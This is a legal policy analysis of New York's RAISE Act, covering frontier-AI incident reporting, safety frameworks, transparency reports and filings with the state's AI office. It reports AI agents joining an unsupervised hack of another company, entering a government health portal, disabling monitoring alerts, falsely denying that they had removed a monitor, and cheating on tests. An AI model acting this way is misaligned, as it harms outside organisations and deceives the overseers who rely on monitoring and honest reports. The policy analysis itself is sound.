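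The hardest question is whether the event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought an intrusion that did so little damage was far from mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. But the requirement concerns risk, so the lack of damage does not settle the question. Hundreds of agents had joined an unsupervised attack on an outside company, and the act lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the ways a catastrophe could occur.

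A California emergency services official, Jonathan Snow, told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, so his answer is a weak guide to how New York should treat the same facts. Given those findings, a cautious developer would report the intrusion, though one that didn't would still have a respectable defense.

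An event that a developer doesn't have to report can still lead to a lawsuit. In November, CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta had sued OpenAI and blamed the hack on a lack of safeguards. New York's act likewise leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place.

On June 18, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI told the responsible agency on September 10 and found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the model did open non-public files.

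This breach would almost certainly not have been reportable. No injuries were known, and public accounts describe a model entering someone else's system without permission, with no sign that it deceived OpenAI. The breach happened during a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), so the exception for evaluations might not have applied, but that exception is relevant only if there was deception.

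Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026). New York's 72-hour deadline would not have applied to the breach, since it covers only critical safety incidents.

**Weakened monitoring, October.** OpenAI disclosed that two agents had interfered with systems it uses to detect misbehavior. One disabled automatic alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitoring tool from a program and then falsely told the user it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that the agents were doing internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rank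 the events among its most severe.

These events fit the statute's wording more closely than the Medicare breach does, although they did far less harm to outsiders. The agents weakened their own developer's monitoring during ordinary work, so the exception for evaluations does not seem to apply. In the case of the disabled alerts, however, the published account does not mention deception, and an agent that openly misreads its instructions has not deceived anyone.

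The false denial is a better candidate. Since this was an internal task, the user presumably worked for OpenAI, so lying to that person would be deception against the developer. OpenAI could argue that the agent had already removed the monitor when it lied, so it did not use deception "to subvert" anything. The state could reply that the lie helped keep the monitor off.

OpenAI's better argument is about risk, since one missing monitor on a coding job is modest evidence of greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pursued their tasks too doggedly, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. The risk argument would be much weaker if similar cases kept appearing, or if the agent had removed the monitor to hide something dangerous. On the known facts, OpenAI probably would not have had to report either event.

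### The argument over warning signs

Only one of the three incidents would plausibly have been reportable, and even that is disputable. Critics consider this a serious defect because the legislature wanted incident reports to help the government notice dangerous capabilities as they emerged. The government will generally know without a report when an AI system has killed dozens of people.

Arnold and Llerena also criticize the deception category because a developer often can't tell whether a model intended to deceive, or whether the event points to a larger danger, until someone has investigated. The law makes those conclusions a condition of reporting, although a report is supposed to help the government reach them. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and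 security.

The present rules also make it hard to know how common such events are. According to the California State Assembly's paper, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests after the Hugging Face intrusion and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The public learned of those cases because Anthropic chose to look for them and publish the results.

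The main argument for narrow definitions is that broad ones would produce more reports than the state could handle. California's emergency services office told Mission Local that the state's law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. The worry is reasonable, because METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, in a report that Arnold and Llerena quote. If developers had to report every such attempt, a small office could spend its time on trivial cases and miss a serious one. Developers might also test less thoroughly if they had to report each strange result.

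That objection applies strongly to a duty to report all deceptive behavior, but much less to a duty to report stolen weights or intrusions into other organizations' systems. Reports of the publicly known intrusions of 2026 would not have overwhelmed any office. The reports are also short, and Arnold and Llerena argue that a duty this light can cover many more events. For less urgent events, they suggest periodic reports, with a brief notice first if a full account would distract staff from containing the problem.

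Other safety-critical industries have faced the same choice. Aviation regulators, for example, collect reports of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) drew on nine case studies from such industries and considered both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. An AI regulator could combine the two by requiring reports of serious events and inviting reports of lesser ones. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on carrying out California's law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see a need for both enough information on serious incidents and a way to sort it.

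A broader definition would still need precise wording. Commenting on another proposal that uses the phrase "critical safety incident," the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. New York's June 2025 bill would have faced a similar problem, since it relied on "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk.

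Some alternatives avoid such judgments by listing events. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident by four triggers, three of which require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

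In New York, DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to require developers to report thefts of model weights that have hurt no one. Creating a separate reporting duty would be legally safer than expanding the definition of "critical safety incident," because a developer could argue that an agency cannot enlarge a definition the legislature wrote.

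## Safety frameworks, transparency reports and the ban on misleading statements

Section 1421 (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026) contains the RAISE Act's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. A nearly identical California section has been in force since January 2026, so there is already some evidence of how companies respond to it.

### The ten matters a framework must cover

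A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each of the following:

1. Using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, such as the AI risk management framework from NIST, the federal standards agency.
2. Setting danger thresholds and testing models against them. A threshold is a level of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, such as being able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent.
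3. Applying safeguards that fit the test results, such as filters that block questions about pathogens.
4. Reviewing the test results and the safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.
5. Using outside parties to assess the risks and check whether the safeguards work.
6. Revising the framework, including what prompts a revision and how the company decides that it has changed a model enough to need a new transparency report.
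7. Protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, by the company's own staff as well as outsiders.
8. Identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them.
9. Making sure that staff carry out all these processes, for example by putting a named executive in charge.
10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risks from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

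The seventh item probably covers most commercial chatbots even after launch. Customers can use the model, but the company has never released its weights.

### Reviewing and changing a framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate," so a company that reviews its framework and finds nothing to change has met the requirement. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* instead describes this as a duty to update annually.

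If the company makes a material change to its safety framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act does not define "material." Correcting a job title would not count, but raising the threshold at which a model needs extra safeguards would. The change does not need state approval, and the act sets no standard for the justification.

Because the publication deadline runs from the change, a company could apparently drop a testing promise on June 1, release a model on June 2 without the test, and publish the new framework on June 30. That would be risky because its website would display an abandoned promise for most of June, which the state could call a misleading statement. The transparency report due on June 2 would also have to summarize the steps the company took under its framework, so a careful reader might notice the missing test.

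### How a company's promises become legal duties

Section 1421 sets no maximum level of risk and requires no particular test. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, said of the equivalent Californian duty, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

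A framework has legal force because the developer must "implement" and "comply with" it. Implementing it means putting its procedures in place, and complying means following them every time. A company that sets up a safety review board but skips it for one launch has implemented its framework without complying with it, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty. A company that follows a weak framework has not broken this duty even if a disaster results, though it may be liable under other laws.

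Holding developers to their own frameworks seems to reward vague promises. Suppose company A promises not to release a model with dangerous biological abilities until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards. Company B promises "appropriate safeguards." Both release similar models after 50 hours of outside testing. A has broken its framework and B probably hasn't, although they took the same care.

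The main reply is that B's framework does not comply with the act. The act requires a framework to address all ten matters "in detail," a phrase the bill's sponsors won in the December 2025 negotiations, and failing to publish a compliant document is a separate violation. The act, as printed by the New York State Senate, also defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and a page of good intentions contains no such protocols. DIGIT could make a rule on how much detail is enough.

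This reply deals with empty frameworks better than with lenient ones. B could describe at length a procedure that almost any model would pass, or say that it uses outside testers only when its managers see a need. The act requires B to describe how it handles "using third parties," but it is unclear whether a company that never uses them can comply by saying so.

There is also a case for letting companies write their own rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. If a legislature had fixed a list of biological tests in 2024, companies might now be running tests that every new model passes or every new model fails. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is more skeptical,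 finding only "partial or vague alignment" between California's law and ten principles of AI governance, including safety and accountability. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who support California's approach, list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state makes in carrying out the law.

### OpenAI's framework against the ten matters

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's legal framework under California's law and its public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. It does not name New York, and OpenAI may revise it before January. The table compares the May text with New York's ten matters, and the last column is a judgment of how well each part meets the "in detail" requirement.

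| Matter | What OpenAI describes | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | An international standard, the NIST framework and other influences, without the parts it adopted from each | Thin |
| Danger thresholds | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Good |
| Safeguards | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but no list of safeguards for each tier | Partial |
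| Review before release or extensive internal use | Tests before release and a written justification, but no separate procedure for extensive internal use | Partial |
| Outside assessors | OpenAI "may" seek help from outside experts | Thin |
| Revisions | A yearly assessment and a public log of changes, but no test for when a model is substantially modified | Partial |
| Security of weights | Encryption, staff screening, logging and approval by more than one person | Good |
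| Incidents | Steps for detecting, ranking and investigating incidents, with fuller procedures in a separate plan | Fair |
| Internal governance | Compliance reviews, and oversight of major changes by a board committee | Fair |
| Risks from internal use | Coverage of internal models "in some cases" | Thin |

The thresholds are the most useful part of OpenAI's framework. A model reaches the middle biological and chemical tier if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. Because the baseline is fixed, a company can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that its rivals' models are just as helpful. The highest cyber tier includes models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

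OpenAI's framework is weakest on internal use. New York requires a description of how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI's framework covers internally deployed models only for that one risk, and only in some cases, which it does not specify. If the Attorney General wanted to challenge the framework as incomplete, this gap and the missing test for substantial modification would be good places to start.

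Much of the wording would also be hard to enforce. OpenAI says it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable." Elsewhere it says, roughly, that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. That describes past practice and doesn't clearly commit the company to doing the same again. The promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk is firmer, but OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable.

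OpenAI also keeps an older document, the Preparedness Framework, which sets out its own approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Keeping two documents may allow a company to make its most ambitious promises outside the one that the state enforces. OpenAI's two documents are not fully separate, however, because the legal framework says they "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for governance details.

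### What a transparency report contains

For a smaller frontier developer, the transparency report can fit on a page. It must contain:

- the developer's website and a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

Large developers must also include in their transparency reports summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took to follow the framework for that model. A company that used no outside evaluators can apparently write "none," unless it committed to using them in its framework.

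AI companies already publish a system card or model card with many of their releases, describing what the model can do and how it performed in safety tests. Under section 1421, such a card can serve as the transparency report if it contains all the required information, including the results of any required assessments.

The developer must publish the report before or when it releases the model, so a complete report published a week after launch is late. A limited preview counts as a release if customers receive the model to use in their work.

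A substantially modified version of an existing model needs its own report. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. Smaller developers have no framework, and the act does not define the term for them. Fixing a display error would not count, but months of extra training that greatly improved a model's hacking ability probably would.

### Models used only inside the company

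Internal use does not count as deployment, so a company can train a model more capable than any on sale and use thousands of copies to write the company's software without publishing a transparency report about the model.

A large developer's framework must still cover such a model, describing how the company reviews risks before using it extensively internally and how it manages those risks afterwards. The public can read this procedure but not the results, which the developer sends to the state in confidential summaries of internal use.

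The Hugging Face intrusion illustrates this division, because most of the agents involved were copies of a model OpenAI had not released. Had the RAISE Act applied, OpenAI would not have owed a transparency report on that model, but it would have had to follow its framework's provisions on internal risks. If the framework had covered those risks as thinly as the May text does, the state might have struggled to identify a promise OpenAI had broken. A smaller developer in the same position would have had no framework at all.

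### False and misleading statements

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not make such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks.

The ban also covers statements outside the documents that section 1421 requires, so a misleading statement in a chief executive's interview or a social media post could break it. The act doesn't define "materially," but in other areas of law a false statement is usually material if it would matter to a reasonable person's decision. A false claim that outside experts had found no way around a model's biological safeguards would almost certainly be material, while a wrong date for a minor test seldom would be.

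A true statement can still mislead. If a model showed dangerous abilities in one of five tests of whether it could help with weapons, the company would mislead readers by announcing only that it had "passed four safety tests". The ban's wording also seems to cover exaggerated danger, such as a start-up's invented claim that its model can disable a power grid.

An exception protects statements only if they were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company that relied on a respected test would be protected even if researchers later found a flaw in it. An executive who sincerely believed a model was safe, but had ignored three warnings from the company's own testers, might meet the good-faith condition but not the reasonableness condition.

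A company that breaks a promise in its framework has failed to comply with the framework. The promise itself was not necessarily a false statement, because the company may have meant it at the time, but a later claim that the company had complied would be false.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, illustrates the kind of statements that could lead to a case. It alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. Under New York's act, the state would have to show that such statements concerned catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could invoke the good-faith exception. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face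 attack. If the state proved that, OpenAI would find it harder to show that any assurances it gave during those weeks were reasonable.

### Redactions

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

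For example, a company might remove the names of the pathogens it used in a test and write that it had withheld them for public safety. It could not remove a bad test result merely because it was embarrassing. Readers often won't be able to tell a legitimate redaction from an improper one, so the unredacted copy the company keeps will be important if the state later investigates. Section 1421 does not itself require the company to hand over that copy, so the Attorney General would have to use her investigative powers to get it.

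### What California's first year has shown

The Midas Project made its first allegation under California's law in February 2026, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

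OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and internal expert judgment that the model lacked such autonomy, though it said it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

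OpenAI's admission could help either side. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the Midas Project, but they tend to give laws that impose penalties a narrow reading, which would favor OpenAI. A framework resembles both, since a company writes it and the state enforces it. The Midas Project argues persuasively that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. A promise does little to constrain a launch if the company can decide what it means in the same document that announces the launch.

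The second allegation, in September, concerned the legal framework OpenAI had published in May. The Midas Project said OpenAI had broken California's law at least three times that year by failing to publish required risk assessments. Forlini found that OpenAI had not published risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The models' system cards had no sections for the framework's four risk categories, which include loss of control.

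OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead, and had given Astra the framework's highest rating for cyber risk. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the legal framework explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

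The wording of the legal framework gives OpenAI a partial defense. Forlini says the framework commits OpenAI to assigning every model a tier in all four categories, but it has no tiers for harmful manipulation and qualifies the use of tiers with "where appropriate and practicable." It also does not clearly commit OpenAI to publishing a tier number.

That defense is much weaker for loss of control. OpenAI writes in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, and that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a model's remaining risk. If it did this for Astra, the law required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the result; if it did not, it seems to have departed from its framework. OpenAI would need to show that it had published the summary elsewhere, or that the tests in its system cards amounted to the same assessment.

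In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project sees these cases as part of a consistent pattern across major AI companies, in which commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. This is the judgment of a campaigning group, and the two allegations described here involve only one company. But the group could identify both possible breaches by comparing published documents, as supporters of these laws hoped outsiders would.

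Neither allegation appears to have led to a ruling or penalty under California's law by early December 2026. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In August, the office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and on September 29 it served a subpoena on OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says the office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws.

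California's Attorney General then sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, according to Barmann (2026), *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Unfair competition claims in California can rest on violations of other statutes, so the title page alone does not rule out an argument based on SB 53.

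The case may still produce evidence about how closely OpenAI follows its own rules. The California Attorney General alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also accused of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. No court has yet tested these claims.

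## What developers must file with the state's AI office

Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports themselves, but they send the filings below to DIGIT, and the public will see very little of them.

| Filing | Who files | When | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | By January 1, 2027, then at least every two years | The company's name, and possibly more |
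| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | At most, anonymous totals in a yearly report |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Normally every three months | Nothing |

### DIGIT and its powers

DIGIT is an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. Hochul proposed it in her 2026 State of the State program as a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance," according to the Business Council of New York State's *2026 State of the State Summary* (2026), so the RAISE Act is only part of its intended work. The law firm Alston & Bird said the act significantly expands DFS's authority, since few AI developers are involved in finance.

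DFS has some relevant experience. Since 2017 it has required the companies it supervises to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, and it already charges them for the cost of supervision. It knows much less about biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control. The state's homeland security division and information technology office are helping to carry out the act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

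On September 21, 2026, a little over three months before the act takes effect, Hochul announced that Marc Gilman would oversee its rollout as DIGIT's deputy director. He was the office's first full-time employee. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and used to run compliance at Theta Lake, a California AI security company. WRFA reported that DFS staff with expertise in cybersecurity and AI were already at work and that more full-time staff would join within weeks or months. Neither outlet gave a headcount. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

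DIGIT can also adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). The section adds that the office "may consider" further reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. Its examples include reporting what happened after an incident and sending DIGIT the frameworks that developers otherwise only have to publish. A developer would have a weak argument that DIGIT can only consider such requirements, not impose them, because any agency can consider things without a law's permission and the sentence would then have no effect.

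By early December 2026, DIGIT did not appear to have issued any rules or guidance under the act. New York agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and accept comments for at least 60 days before adopting it. Unless DIGIT uses an emergency procedure, developers will probably start 2027 with only the statute and the portal's form to go by.

The rulemaking power is limited because Section 1429 is mostly about information. Hochul said in September that the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch," a means of shutting a model down. A rule requiring developers to build one would be open to challenge, so a new statute would be safer.

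### Registration

The New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the state's costs. This is a registration system rather than a license, because the section sets no safety test and gives DIGIT no express power to reject a complete and accurate filing. The office can, however, fine a company for each day it has no current statement on file.

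The disclosure statement must give:

- the company's identity and every name it does business under;
- its main address and the address of each office in New York;
- its major owners;
- three people whom DIGIT and other government bodies can contact about the act.

This list includes nothing about the company's models, such as how many frontier models it has or how much compute it used to train them. But the section also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office," so DIGIT can probably add such questions to the form.

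The ownership rules are much stricter for private companies. A private developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. Beneficial owners are those who enjoy the benefits of ownership, even if the shares are in another name. If a private lab's founder owns 12%, one fund owns 7%, another owns 4%, and a third sold a 6% stake three years ago, the lab must name all of them except the fund with 4%. A publicly traded developer lists only owners of 50% or more, so with the same shareholders it would name nobody. The gap may exist partly because federal securities law already makes most holders of more than 5% of a listed company disclose their stakes.

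The wording is less clear for a lab that is a subsidiary of a listed company. The lab is closely held and its parent is publicly traded, so it seems to fall under both rules. It would have to name its parent under either rule, but only the 5% rule would require it to list former owners.

A company must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model is transferred or the information in the statement changes materially. Adding a new investor with a 6% stake would presumably count as a material change. AI start-ups raise money often, so some may have to renew several times a year. The section does not say how many days a company has to renew after a change, so a cautious company would file at once.

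A company that grows into the upper tier also gets no grace period. It must have a statement on file on the January 1 when its status changes, probably before its accountants have closed the previous year's books.

DFS divides the cost of administering the act among the large developers in "pro rata shares," but the section does not specify what the shares depend on. If the cost were $10 million a year and five companies registered, each would pay $2 million under equal shares. If DFS divided the cost by revenue, a company with half of the group's combined revenue would pay $5 million. Either sum would be small for a company of this size, but the smallest of the five would pay less under the second method. The fee covers only the cost of this act, so the state will have to fund DIGIT's other work another way.

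DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have registered. If a well-known AI company is missing from the list, it either believes the act does not cover it or has failed to register, and journalists can ask which. Smaller frontier developers do not register, so DIGIT may not know that one exists until the developer reports an incident.

### What an incident report contains

DIGIT must set up a way for developers to report critical safety incidents, the four kinds of grave event the act defines. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) lists four things a report has to include:

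1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A developer could fit all this into a paragraph. It might report that on March 2, outside any test, a model used by its own engineers hid its activity from the company's monitoring software while it looked for ways into other companies' systems. The section does not require the developer to explain the cause, describe its response or say whether the danger has passed. Such a short report makes the 72-hour deadline realistic, but DIGIT may have to ask for most of what it needs to know.

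A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report, but it apparently has no duty to, even if its first report was badly wrong. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk offers some protection, but a company that honestly underestimated an incident has not clearly broken it. Corrections to earlier reports would be a sensible subject for one of DIGIT's first rules.

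Developers that release their model weights may know little about an incident caused by someone else's modified version of the model. In her signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine reproduced, Hochul promised that a report in such cases could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. Section 1422 contains no such provision, but nothing in it prevents a developer from describing those limits.

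Members of the public, such as an engineer at an AI company or a hospital whose systems a model has damaged, can also report incidents. DIGIT must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so it can ignore obviously baseless reports and also, in principle, a serious warning. If DIGIT passes a public report to the developer, the developer may then know enough for its own reporting deadline to start.

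### The 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines

Under Section 1422, the 72 hours start either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. A separate 24-hour deadline applies if the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

Suppose engineers at a frontier developer have enough facts by 15:00 on Tuesday to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. At 09:00 on Wednesday, they discover that people are in immediate danger. At 10:00 on Thursday, the company's safety board formally determines that the incident occurred.

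| What happens | When | Deadline it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Facts support a reasonable belief | Tuesday 15:00 | Report to DIGIT by Friday 15:00 |
| Company discovers an imminent danger to life | Wednesday 09:00 | Notice to a suitable authority by Thursday 09:00 |
| Company makes a formal determination | Thursday 10:00 | Report to DIGIT by Sunday 10:00 |

The two deadlines for reporting to DIGIT are 43 hours apart. Section 1422 joins them with "or" and does not specify which applies.

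Under the stricter reading, the earlier deadline applies and the report is due on Friday. Otherwise a company could extend its deadline by delaying the board meeting, and the reasonable-belief trigger would achieve little. The bill's history also supports this reading, because the sponsors won that trigger as a concession in the December 2025 negotiations. The legislature could instead have copied the 72-hour rule in DFS's cybersecurity regulation, which starts the clock only when a company determines that an incident has occurred.

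A developer that filed on Sunday morning would argue that "or" gives it two ways to comply. It could add that courts tend to read penalty laws narrowly, and that the stricter reading makes the determination trigger almost redundant, since a company rarely determines that an incident has occurred before it has grounds to believe so. Hochul's memo would help the developer a little, because in it the 72 hours run only from "the determination that a critical safety incident has occurred." But the memo summarized a deal in December, and the text she signed in March includes both triggers.

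The stricter reading is better, mainly because the looser one lets a company choose its own deadline. A developer can avoid the dispute by filing by 15:00 on Friday and amending the report after the board has met. It also shouldn't count on the weekend for extra time. New York's General Construction Law moves many weekend deadlines to the next business day, but it refers to periods counted from a certain day and may not extend one counted in hours.

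Companies may also disagree with the state about when they learned something. Courts commonly treat a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job. If an engineer on the incident team understood the facts on Tuesday and the legal department heard on Wednesday, the 72 hours probably began on Tuesday. An automatic alert that nobody had read is a harder case, because "learning" suggests that a person must take in the information.

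The 24-hour notice goes to whatever authority suits the incident, such as the police or a public health agency, and not necessarily to DIGIT. It does not clearly replace the report to DIGIT, so a developer in this position should plan to send both. In the example, the notice is due an hour before the safety board meets, so a company that waits for its board before calling the police would miss the deadline.

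This urgent duty applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If thieves copy a model's weights and the developer learns that they plan to attack a hospital the next day, the act does not require a warning, because the theft has not yet hurt anyone.

### Reporting under a federal standard instead

DIGIT can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of New York's if it first adopts a rule designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to New York's incident-reporting requirements or stricter, and it must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A federal rule that gave developers 48 hours to report the same events would qualify easily. If a federal rule covered more events but allowed ten days, DIGIT would have to decide how much the delay mattered.

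A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to DIGIT. From then on, meeting the federal standard counts as meeting New York's 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines, and failing to meet it violates New York law. Federal guidance is normally only advice, but a developer that had chosen to follow a designated guidance document could face a state penalty for departing from it. The developer must also send DIGIT a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to the federal authorities. If the federal standard later became too weak, DIGIT would have to withdraw the designation.

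The option covers only incident reporting, so a New York developer that uses it would still have to register, publish its documents and send in its internal-use summaries. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) finds that California's option is equally narrow, but that Illinois also accepts federal standards in place of its rules on frameworks and outside audits.

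For now, developers have few federal reporting rules to choose from. Morrison Foerster noted in September 2026 that Congress had not yet enacted a comprehensive AI framework. A House bill introduced on June 25 would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Even if the bill became law, reporting what a model could do might not be equivalent to reporting what has happened. President Trump's December 2025 executive order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting and disclosure standard, but the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the commission had never issued such rules for AI developers.

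### Summaries of risks from internal use

A large frontier developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Summaries are normally due every three months, but a developer can follow another reasonable schedule if DIGIT agrees.

These summaries are the state's only regular source of information about models that companies have not released. Narayan observes that AI companies often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In a February note, the law firm Mintz (2026) saw the coverage of purely internal models as a sign that New York meant to regulate how companies develop AI as well as what they sell to consumers.

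The summaries have some weaknesses as a warning system. The duty covers "any assessment," so a company that has made none in the past three months may have nothing to send. However, its framework must describe how it assesses internal risks, and if it commits to quarterly assessments there, missing one would violate the framework. Section 1422 also doesn't specify a summary's contents or length, and it doesn't expressly allow DIGIT to demand the full assessment.

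Three months is a long interval for this kind of risk. If the act had applied in 2026 and OpenAI had filed by calendar quarter, it would have sent a summary around the start of July, days before its models attacked Hugging Face, and another around the start of October. The July summary would have helped only if OpenAI had already assessed the chance of its models escaping from a hacking test. The company could also have argued that a safety test is not "internal use," a term the act does not appear to define. The state depends on incident reports for sudden events, while the summaries are better suited to gradual changes, such as a company handing more and more of its own work to models with fewer safeguards.

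### The exemption from public-records law

Section 1422(6) exempts incident reports from New York's Freedom of Information Law (Article 6 of the Public Officers Law), which lets anyone request records from a state agency. The exemption seems to cover reports from the public as well as from developers, since both go to DIGIT under the same section.

The second half of the exemption appears to cite the wrong section. It covers a report of assessments of risk from internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one," but section 1421 deals with frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. The duty to send the summaries is in section 1422(2). A journalist could argue that the exemption describes a kind of report that doesn't exist, so the summaries remain open to request.

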